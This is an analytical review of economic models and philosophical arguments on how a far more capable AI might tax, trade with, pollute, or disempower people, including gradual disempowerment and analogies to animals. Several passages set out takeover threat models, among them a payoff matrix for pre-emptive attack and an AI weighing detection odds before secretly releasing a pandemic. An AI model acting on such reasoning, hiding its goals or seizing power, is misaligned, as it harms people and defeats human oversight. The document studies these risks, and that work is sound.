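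The model also does not guarantee that people keep 4 units. If they would still produce 10 while keeping only 1, the AI could tax them 9. Taxation would then require a discount factor of only 0.125, so even a fairly impatient AI would choose it, but people would be much poorer. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to enslavement. An AI that owned people would provide food, health care and education to the extent that these increased what it could extract.

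### Pollution, and paying an AI to stop

Thompson extends the model to pollution, which he treats as taking an environmental resource from people without paying. If people can penalize the AI and lose less by doing so than they lose from the pollution, the AI will avoid polluting. A single patient AI that depends on people's future output will choose a sustainable level of pollution, because more would reduce what it collects later. With the earlier numbers, a dirty process yields 10 now but only 2 a period afterwards, because it makes the workers ill, while a cleaner one yields 6 throughout.

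This gives the AI a reason to protect people only if their work is useful to it. If the smoke blows over a retirement town, the residents' illnesses don't reduce the AI's income. The dirty process still yields 10, so the AI would prefer it to the cleaner one however patient it is.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in people's resources but harms them while pursuing its goal. Following Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, if defining and enforcing the deal did not cost too much. He adds that the greater the damage, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. But they may still not have enough, like the factory's neighbours, who had only 20 to spend. It is also unclear what people could offer an AI that needs nothing they own. If it did want something from them, it could threaten more damage to raise its price, and people would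 need some way to hold it to the agreement.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that people would still have something to sell to a superior AI. Trade depends on how much of one good each party gives up to produce another. The table shows what an AI and a person could each do in an hour.

| Producer | Doses of medicine in an hour | Or repairs in an hour | Doses given up for each repair |
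|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could make 2 doses of medicine. A person could make only a tenth of a dose in the time they need for a repair. Both are therefore better off if the AI gives the person between 0.1 and 2 doses per repair. At 1 dose per repair, a person who does ten repairs receives 10 doses instead of making 1. The AI gives away 10 doses but saves enough time to make 20.

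The gain might still be too small to live on. However well the person bargains, the AI will not give more than 20 doses for an hour of work. The value of those doses depends on how scarce AI is. Suppose developers can keep adding computers, and each extra hour of AI work costs $1. Competition between AI producers would push the price of 100 doses down to about $1, so 20 doses would be worth about 20 cents. Someone who needs $2 of food and shelter for every hour worked could not survive on this wage, even though it is more than the one cent they would earn by making medicine on their own.

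*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that whether a stronger AI would trade with people depends largely on what it runs short of. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need specialised AI chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and let people starve, since people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might remove an energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. They think people could become very wealthy by maintaining servers, because keeping the chips running would be worth a great deal to the AI. However, the more chips the AI can make, the less it saves from each hour of human work.

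Comparative advantage also does not protect people from having their property taken. The theory compares trading with working alone and leaves out the option of taking what the other party has. In the example, the AI gains 10 doses an hour by trading. If it could gain 15 by using the person's land and electricity itself, and nobody could stop it, it would do better by taking them.

### Why legal rights for AI might make trade safer

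Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds unwanted goals in its AI will usually delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the developer. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people before they act. The table gives the payoffs in their model, where an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

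| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving the AI a right not to be deleted would be enough. People would have to give something up to honour it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later.

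One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Contracts would allow enforceable small-scale bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would discourage people from threatening to damage it to get better terms. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each bargain. After 1,667 bargains, each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

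This calculation ignores discounting. With enough discounting, no number of bargains would be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number required. If each bargain counts for 0.999 as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For any number to be enough, each bargain would have to count for more than 0.9994 as much as the one before. An AI that made one bargain a day would therefore have to value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today. More frequent or more valuable bargains would relax this condition.

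Conflict also remains possible after the AI receives these rights, because a side that expects the other to attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence comes from conflicts between people, in which neither side could do without human labour.

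Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from human work. Rights might even help a weaker AI reach that position by letting it earn money and buy what it needs to become more powerful. To reduce this danger, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and would deny AI systems broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves. They also suggest a device that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that a takeover would always bring the AI heavy losses.

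For outsiders, the duties that come with these rights may matter more than the rights. A court can fine an AI that owns property or order it to compensate someone it has injured. But if an AI and a landowner sign a contract that lets the AI pollute the town next door, the townspeople still need a court or government that can enforce the law against the AI.

### Do differing values lead to compromise?

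Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole them. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy them instead. It would also have less reason to hide its goals.

One critic replied to the essay that an AI that would gain by breaking the law will look for a way to do so undetected, whatever the law forbids. Barnett answered that differences in values do not normally cause conflict by themselves. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails. War harms both sides, so both could do better by agreeing to a division in advance. Barnett accepts that this argument does not cover an AI that valued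 stealing for its own sake, because property rights would not satisfy it, but he thinks such goals would be rare.

An example from Salib and Goldstein shows why compromise is usually possible. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 10%. The AI can expect 81% and people 9%. A peaceful agreement is still possible, but it would leave people with 9% to 19%.

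The critic also pointed out that some harms are profitable only if they stay secret. An AI might gain from starting a pandemic, because AI systems do not get sick. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, would have 200 if it escaped detection, and would lose everything if caught. With a 40% chance of being caught, it can expect to end up with 120, so it gains on average by releasing the disease. People would happily pay it to refrain, but it cannot ask for money without revealing the plan. If it could, the compromise would be extortion, and it or another AI could make the same demand again. With these numbers, people could deter the AI by raising the chance of detection above 50%. That depends on their ability to catch and punish it, which is also why the AI in Thompson's first case bought its zinc.

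### When people have nothing to offer or threaten

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But his formula suggests that even a perfectly patient AI would take everything once it could get as much without people as it could by taxing them. The other arguments fail under similar conditions. Comparative advantage requires that the AI still gain something from human work, and the contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose require gains on both sides. Barnett's paperclip maker obeys the law because people can deactivate it. Mohseni quantifies the loss of people's usefulness with a threshold of 0.8 for AI independence, but these arguments do not depend on that exact figure.

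Even then, people might have some protection, because an AI may not want what they have, and taking it would require time and energy that the AI could use elsewhere. Thompson relies on this when he assumes that an AI would rather ignore people living at subsistence than rob them. People might survive because they owned too little to be worth robbing, but they would still be exposed to the AI's pollution and to its demand for any land or energy that later became valuable.

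Avoiding catastrophe is also a much lower standard than leaving people as well off as they were before AI. In the taxation example, people keep 4 of the 10 units they produce. If they kept all 10 before the AI arrived, they have permanently lost 60% of their income, though Thompson would still count this as avoiding catastrophe. Better technology could make up the loss, but only if the AI let people keep enough of the extra output. If they produced 30 units and the AI still took 60%, they would keep 12. But the AI has no reason to hold its tax at 60%. If people would produce 30 units while keeping only 4, it could take the other 26.

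## Arguments about people whose labour is no longer needed

People could lose their leverage even if no AI robbed or threatened them. Most adults have some leverage because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. If AI could do that work, people could still strike or resign, but employers would lose little when they did.

### How the cost of computing limits pay

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to wages if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do every kind of paid work, given enough computing power. He finds that no worker would earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

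Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $2. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour. If bookkeepers accept $1.50, their employer saves 50 cents an hour, so other employers have a reason to offer slightly more, and competition pushes pay up to about $2. Pay does not fall to zero, because computing remains scarce and each hour of human work frees some of it for other uses.

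Some jobs might never be worth automating. Restrepo uses "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy, and "supplementary work" for work that does not, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, firms eventually automate every kind of bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI will not take over most human work, though Restrepo presents it only as a possibility. In these jobs too, the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker limits pay. If replacing a potter costs $30 an hour in computing, firms will leave the work to potters only while potters earn less than $30 an hour.

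The limit does not rise as computing power grows. Suppose workers add 10 units of output and computers add 90. If computing power then grows elevenfold, computers add 990 and workers still add 10. The workers' share of income falls from 10% to 1%, although their pay has not changed. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers can now perform about 10^21, and that they might eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would together perform fewer than 10^28. The 10^54 estimate is very speculative, but the workers' share approaches zero as long as computing power keeps growing without bound.

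Physical work might slow this down. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, can take a machine enormous amounts of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a 2025 note, extends the theory to allow for this and finds that people could keep doing essential physical tasks for a long time if those tasks need more computing than the economy can spare. They would then keep a positive share of income, and would keep it permanently if computing stopped growing.

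### When wages fall and when they keep rising

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also examines what happens to wages before AI can do everything. Automation makes workers more productive at the tasks that remain, but it also puts them in competition with machines. Wages therefore depend on whether firms build machines fast enough to keep human workers scarce.

A simplified example shows why. Ten workers and some machines make a product, and each does one unit of work a day. Each product takes one unit of work, divided among many tasks, and is useless if any task is left undone. The table gives pay in products per day.

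| Share of the work machines can do | Machines available | Products made | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| 70% | 30 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 30 | 40 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 110 | 1 |

When machines can do 50% or 70% of the work, some of the 30 machines are idle. An extra machine would add nothing, so competition gives the whole output to the workers. When machines can do 90% of the work, 30 machines are too few to do all of that share, so some workers have to do the rest of it. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra machine. Building 70 more machines makes workers scarce again and raises their pay to 10. Once machines can do all the work, pay drops to 1 however many machines there are.

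Korinek and Suh prove that full automation makes wages collapse regardless of how much people save and invest. In their simulations, if AI can do everything within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse. In another simulation, AI automates many jobs at once and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover when investment catches up. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough hard ones always remain, wages can rise forever.

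Restrepo reaches a more reassuring result, proving that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did in an economy with no computing at all, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But people today already earn more than that because they work with machines, so the result does not guarantee that wages would stay above the pre-AI baseline. Wages could still collapse, as they do in the table, where workers end up with the same pay as when they had no machines, only a tenth of what they earned just before full automation. The result also covers only workers as a group, so some could lose while others gain.

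The proof also requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fell, which would leave a tenant who owned no land worse off. Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs such as minerals can hold back growth and make the fall in wages worse.

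### Would there always be new work?

Earlier technologies eliminated many jobs, but people found new ones. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, employers will still need workers, and the limit on pay will never apply to everyone.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all of this could do the new job as soon as it appeared. New jobs therefore protect wages only if they include tasks that machines still cannot do. They suggest that such tasks might run out because the brain's computing capacity is finite, but they treat this as one possibility among several.

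People may also prefer a human for some jobs even when a machine could do them equally well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible. If people always spent 5% of their income on services that only a human could provide, the workers who provided them would receive at least 5% of all income, and their pay would rise as the economy grew.

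Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. This excludes the possibility that people will value some work because a human does it. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to recover, but less so for a choir or a football match, where the audience may care that the performers are human.

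Jobs such as singing could provide an income without giving workers much leverage. Singers on strike would disappoint their audiences, but they could not bring a country to a halt as power-station engineers now can. Restrepo similarly says that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but would hardly be affected in a world with AGI.

Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this might bring workers large gains, but at the cost of a growing fraction of output. A government would have to accept that loss while competing with countries that had not slowed automation.

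### How firms could gain at the expense of workers and customers

Pigou's reasoning about cheaper machines implies that a fall in wages need not be a loss to society as a whole. Acemoglu argues that firms may still automate more than is socially useful. Wages are often higher than the value of what workers could do elsewhere, so part of what a firm saves by replacing workers is a loss to them rather than a gain to society.

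Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, but she could produce only $20 an hour in her next best job. A machine could replace her for $25 an hour. The firm automates and saves $5, while she moves to the other job and loses $10. The machine costs $25 and frees labour worth $20, so the total loss is $5. Competition does not prevent this, because a rival that kept its workers would have higher costs. Taxes on wages can widen the gap between what her labour costs the firm and what it is worth elsewhere, if the firm pays no equivalent tax on the machine.

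If the machine cost only $5, the firm would save $25 and the worker would still lose $10. Society would gain $15 overall, and the firm could compensate her out of its savings, but it would have no reason to. Better AI can therefore increase society's gain from automation without reducing the harm to the people it replaces.

Acemoglu also warns that companies could use AI to extract more from consumers. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and three customers would pay at most $28, $20 and $12. A seller that must charge everyone the same price does best at $20. It sells two units and earns a profit of $20, while the first customer gains $8. If AI allows the seller to estimate the most each person would pay, it can charge $28, $20 and $12. Its profit rises to $30, and none of the customers gains anything.

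This is not wasteful, because the third customer now gets the product. But the same data could help a firm find people who overestimate what a product is worth to them and sell them things they will regret buying. Acemoglu's account is theoretical, and the size of these harms depends on how far wages exceed workers' alternatives and how well firms can predict what customers will pay.

### Why economies and governments have served people

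People stand to lose more than wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these institutions needed people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But governments and firms have also had to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative because they needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

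People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee and ship it around the world because people with wages will buy it. If AI replaced these workers, companies would pay more attention to whoever received the income instead. AI companies might also outbid households for land and energy, which could make necessities unaffordable even while the economy boomed.

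The loss could begin before AI can do a job. Students have less reason to spend years learning to be translators if they expect AI to translate better by the time they graduate, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled translators would make firms turn to AI sooner.

A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy enough to work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would risk more by losing those companies than by neglecting its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that depend on oil revenue.

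Governments also need soldiers, police and officials. These people can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a mutiny. A government with autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to obey such an order, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want such systems for ordinary reasons too, such as cheaper administration and fear of falling behind a rival country.

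*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models how capitalism survives its crises. In the model, an elite gives the rest of the population just enough to keep them from rebelling, so the threat of revolt matters even when no revolt occurs. If AI policing reduced what people could expect to gain from a revolt from 30 units to 5, the elite would have to concede only 5. This fits research the paper cites by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when signs of a possible revolution were stronger. But real elites sometimes concede more than they must, out of conviction or because they disagree among themselves.

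Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually declined as others spread. If AI systems wrote, selected and circulated most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even while it harmed its human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument. People would still choose what to read, and many would probably avoid ideas that visibly harmed them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that what people want to read depends partly on what they have already read.

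### How one loss could lead to another

People who lost influence in one area could use another to recover it. If they could no longer earn much, for example, they could vote for higher taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies could also use their economic power to influence politics and public opinion. A company that replaced its staff with AI could spend some of the savings on lobbying against such taxes and persuading the public that they were harmful. The former staff would have less money to oppose it and could no longer strike. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence politicians and public attitudes, even though it still needed workers and customers.

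Government support could leave people more vulnerable even if it meets their basic needs. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. If the government later cut the payments, citizens could not put pressure on it by threatening to stop working.

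Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without anyone planning it. Firms would adopt AI to keep up with competitors, and politicians would permit it to get growth. People might be well off for much of the time this was happening. The paper distinguishes a relative loss of power, in which people remain rich but decide less and less, from an absolute loss, in which they can no longer secure necessities.

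The argument covers how the losses could reinforce each other but includes no estimate of how strongly. Wealth, votes and culture already influence one another, and in many countries these connections have helped keep ordinary people fairly powerful. They might continue to do so if people kept enough of any one of the three.

### Who would gain

In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing eventually receive almost all income. He suggests that governments could share it through a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first, but perhaps only until firms have built enough of it. After that, it might earn no more than other capital. Owners of things that nobody can make more of, such as some land and minerals, could keep gaining for longer, for the same reasons that those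 who control scarce inputs have leverage in Mohseni's model.

AI companies' profits would depend on how much they competed. If many companies sold equally good AI, most of the benefit would go to customers as lower prices. If one company were far ahead, it could charge businesses almost as much as they saved on wages. Governments could gain revenue and a cheaper civil service, and officials would no longer depend on the people who used to staff it.

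Some workers would also gain for a time. Restrepo notes that people whose tasks AI cannot yet do could earn large premiums until it can. How suddenly the premiums disappear depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate slowly and total wages rise as they do. If computing is plentiful and firms lack only better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay for the people whose work it automates. Korinek and Suh describe a scenario in which a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while most workers earn much less.

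### Living on assets instead of wages

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, challenges the economic part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he describes as very rough. He accepts that human wages could disappear. But if AI systems cannot own property, he says, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them, who could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

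This shows that people in general need not become poor. But it does not help someone with no savings, and Davidson says that only a small fraction of people would own most of the assets. One of his proposals is for governments to tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. A fund of $400,000 that earned 5% a year would pay $20,000 a year, without the government having to approve each year's payment.

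Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. Another participant pointed out that a theft does less lasting damage to someone who can still earn a wage than to a pensioner, who may be unable to eat after losing his pension. In the example, a worker with a salary of $50,000 and a fund of $400,000 could survive the loss of the fund, but if she had no salary, that loss would leave her with no income.

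Savings might also give people some leverage for as long as firms needed to borrow them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation can fund its own expansion without workers' savings. It treats this as separate from whether machines can do all the work, so firms could stop needing workers' savings before or after they stop needing their labour. Even while firms still needed the money, millions of small savers would find it hard to act together to withhold it.

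*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals for sharing income at three stages, in which AI is first a tool, then automates some essential tasks, and finally automates all of them. Such comparisons can show which policy would most reduce inequality if a government adopted it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether a government would adopt such a policy.

### Whether votes would be enough

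In a democracy, people who lost their jobs would keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this to defend a proposal that AI agents operate through a new kind of corporation. In response to worries about disempowerment, it argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to those whom automation displaces.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might depend on AI to interpret existing laws and to draft and carry out new ones. Citizens would struggle to criticise decisions they could not understand, and officials who ignored the public would no longer risk a strike or a shortage of recruits.

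AI could also make votes easier to influence. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change what people want. A single elite does best by dividing the public as evenly as possible, and it moves toward that division faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. When two elites compete, each may instead have reason to unite the public around its own position so that the other cannot win people over later. The model assumes that persuasion works and that elites control it. If opposition groups could afford the same tools, they might cancel out some of the effect.

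The history of the vote offers some support to both sides. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that promises an elite makes during a crisis are not credible once the danger has passed, so people insist on voting rights and constitutional protections that will outlast it. On this account, rights can keep protecting people after the threat that led to them has weakened. But most of those rights survived in societies that still needed workers and soldiers, so there is little historical evidence of how long they would last without that need.

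### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson's main objection is that the argument points to power becoming concentrated in a few hands rather than everyone losing it. He agrees that a government could neglect citizens whose work it did not need. He doubts that the leaders of governments and AI companies would also lose power if their AI did what they wanted. He argues that they would have truthful advisers to warn them and would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

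Kulveit replies that people can hold power formally without exercising it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. An AI that served the government as an institution might leave a president with little to do except sign what it prepared. If it served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and their successors overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one.

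Leaders might also give power away knowingly. In one reply to Davidson, a ruler accepts a deal that keeps him rich for a hundred years and then gives his domain to an AI. Rivals who refused such deals could fall behind. Davidson thinks a ruler with well-aligned AI could avoid this choice by handing his affairs to a system that would continue to pursue his interests. He adds that such a system could make better decisions than human leaders, who are often selfish or incompetent.

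The disagreement matters less to people who would be outside the small group either way, because an AI aligned with its controllers need not protect anyone else. Some governments that controlled such an AI would surely look after their citizens, but citizens would then depend on their rulers' goodwill or on institutions that still constrained those rulers.

Davidson also argues that because the process is gradual, people can wait and respond as they learn more. Mohseni's model suggests that waiting could hurt them, since people get better terms while they can still withhold something. *Position* (2026) makes the same argument about governments. It proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before AI supplies most of their revenue, because afterwards they may have little reason to spend the money on their citizens.

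## Comparisons with how humans treat other species

People who fear that a stronger AI would disregard humanity often point to how humans treat chickens or ants, while those who are less worried point to well-fed dogs. Such comparisons are informative only if they identify why the animals are treated that way and the same cause could operate between AI and people. For example, farmers crowd chickens into sheds partly because customers want cheap meat and partly because competing farmers do it. The first reason does not carry over, since an AI would not want to eat people. The second might, because competition could push AI systems or their owners to treat people worse than they otherwise would.

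Reassuring examples need the same scrutiny. Many dogs live comfortably because their owners enjoy their company, but this is weak evidence about how an AI would treat people unless there is some reason to expect the AI to enjoy human company.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), that people follow rules of property and promise-keeping because those rules are useful, and stop following them when they no longer are. For example, nobody claims to own the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will save them without asking whose it is.

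Hume then imagined a species that lived among people and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only compassion would limit what people took.

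Hume thought that people plainly stood in this position toward animals. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as superior to the "Indians", and had abandoned even humanity in dealing with them. He thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in a condition like slavery, but that women could usually win over enough individual men to prevent it. A weak group may therefore gain some protection by dividing the strong one.

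Hume made both a prediction and a moral claim, and a reader can accept the prediction alone. Many philosophers would say that the creatures have rights however weak they are, but a right that nobody enforces does not stop a stronger party from imposing costs. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that the creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. They still have no part in the conventions that create rights, so their ability to reason does not protect them.

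People are not yet powerless against AI, because they can switch it off, sue its owners or stop paying for it. If they lost those powers, Hume's argument would explain why nothing restrained an AI that already had a reason to harm them, but it would not give the AI that reason. The animal cases differ mainly in the reason humans had for harming the animals.

### Farmed animals

Farmed animals bear an external cost in the ordinary sense, because the farmer and the customer agree on the price of a chicken and the chicken has no say. Customers get cheaper food, and farms, feed suppliers and supermarkets earn income. Constance Li writes in *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* that the world's supply of meat and dairy has never been larger, and that technology has made factory farming the main way of producing it. Antibiotics, for example, let farmers keep animals close together in poor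 conditions.

In *The dangers of AI farming*, the philosophers Virginie Simoneau-Gilbert and Jonathan Birch cite 2017 figures that put 99% of farmed animals in the United States in industrial farms. Farmers usually slaughter chickens raised for meat by the time they are six weeks old, and pigs by five or six months.

Competition can lead farmers to keep their chickens crowded even if they care about them. Suppose a farmer earns 30 cents on each chicken, and giving each one more space would cost 40 cents. If he provides the space and his competitors do not, he cannot raise his price and loses 10 cents a bird. If a law requires every farm to provide the space, the price can rise by about 40 cents and he can earn roughly what he did before.

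Animal welfare laws exist even though animals cannot bargain, partly because some people care about animals and can vote, protest and choose what to buy. The laws depend on these people's leverage over farmers and politicians, and vary widely. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch report that the European Union limits how densely farmers may stock animals, but that industry lobbying seems to have stalled progress toward banning cages. The United States has no federal limit on stocking density. Canada has laws against animal cruelty but no federal regulations that directly require humane treatment on farms, and China has some of the world's weakest animal welfare laws.

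These laws show that a group with no bargaining power can still receive some protection if a powerful group cares about it a little, but that this protection can be limited when it costs the powerful group money. An AI that cared a little about people's welfare might likewise spare them the harms it could easily avoid and still impose the rest.

The comparison with farming is limited because AI may not need from people what farmers need from hens. Farmers need eggs, but hens cannot withhold them to get more room, so being useful gives hens no leverage. People can refuse to work, although an AI or its owner that depended on them would have a reason to take that ability away. An AI that did not need people at all would have no reason to farm them.

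### Ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that people do not trade with ants because ants are too insignificant. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this reply misidentifies the obstacle. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops and carrying glue into small cracks. People could not get most of these services by force.

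She estimates the cost of employing ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, and she allows $5 in case the ants want more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that, so the ants could clean it for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the ants could be several times less productive and still be worth hiring.

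Grace argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what to do or what the ants would get in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a simple deal, such as honey in the garden for ants that leave the house, would help both sides. AI systems can communicate with people, so Grace concludes that this obstacle would not apply to them.

Grace's critics reply that ants lack more than language. To clean a cafeteria on request, ants would have to understand what counts as clean and keep working after they had eaten enough. A much more capable AI might find people similarly hard to use for its more complicated projects. Grace answers that the weaker side can make useful bargains without sharing all of the stronger side's concepts. People would understand a simple deal such as "Move out of the way and you will not be harmed."

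Communication also does not always lead to trade. People teach dogs and horses to follow commands, but they generally own these animals and decide what they receive. A dog that appears in a profitable film may get only a treat. Understanding instructions can make a creature easier to control without improving what it gets in return.

The most important objection for AI concerns cost. If a robot could clean the cafeteria for $1 a day, nobody would pay the ants $5, even if they could talk. Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. But she thinks this could happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for some time. Comparative advantage might extend that period, but it does not guarantee enough pay to live on.

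Her argument removes one reason for expecting AI to ignore people, and leaves open how long people would have something worth buying.

### Horses

Horses in the United States were useful and understood instructions, but machines still replaced them at work. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives figures for horses and mules during the spread of engines. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) records how much cropland farmers used to feed these animals.

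| Year | Horses and mules | Cropland used to feed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 93 million acres |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 65 million acres |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 5 million acres |

Horse numbers fell faster off farms than on them. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, horses and tractors worked side by side for decades, because horses remained useful as long as tractors could not do some essential jobs. Early tractors could plow but could not cultivate a field of growing crops, and manufacturers introduced a general-purpose tractor only in 1924.

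Farmers used the cropland to grow food and fibre instead, and dairy cows and beef cattle took over most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had used. Customers probably paid less for food as a result. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was also saving farmers the work of about 1.7 million people a year. But they think the extra output from the land almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices, which contributed to farmers' troubles between the wars.

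These figures do not measure how much horses suffered. A horse population can shrink because owners breed fewer animals, without anyone killing a horse early. The horses that remained may have had easier lives than those that hauled carts through cities.

Horse numbers later recovered in part, as people began to keep horses for pleasure. Kilby reports an estimate of 9.2 million in 2003. Surveys from that period disagree widely because they count different owners and animals, but she considers this estimate the most complete. It is mildly encouraging that horses survived after people stopped needing their labor, because people liked them. But the new population was only about a third of the old one, and its size depended on how many horses people wanted.

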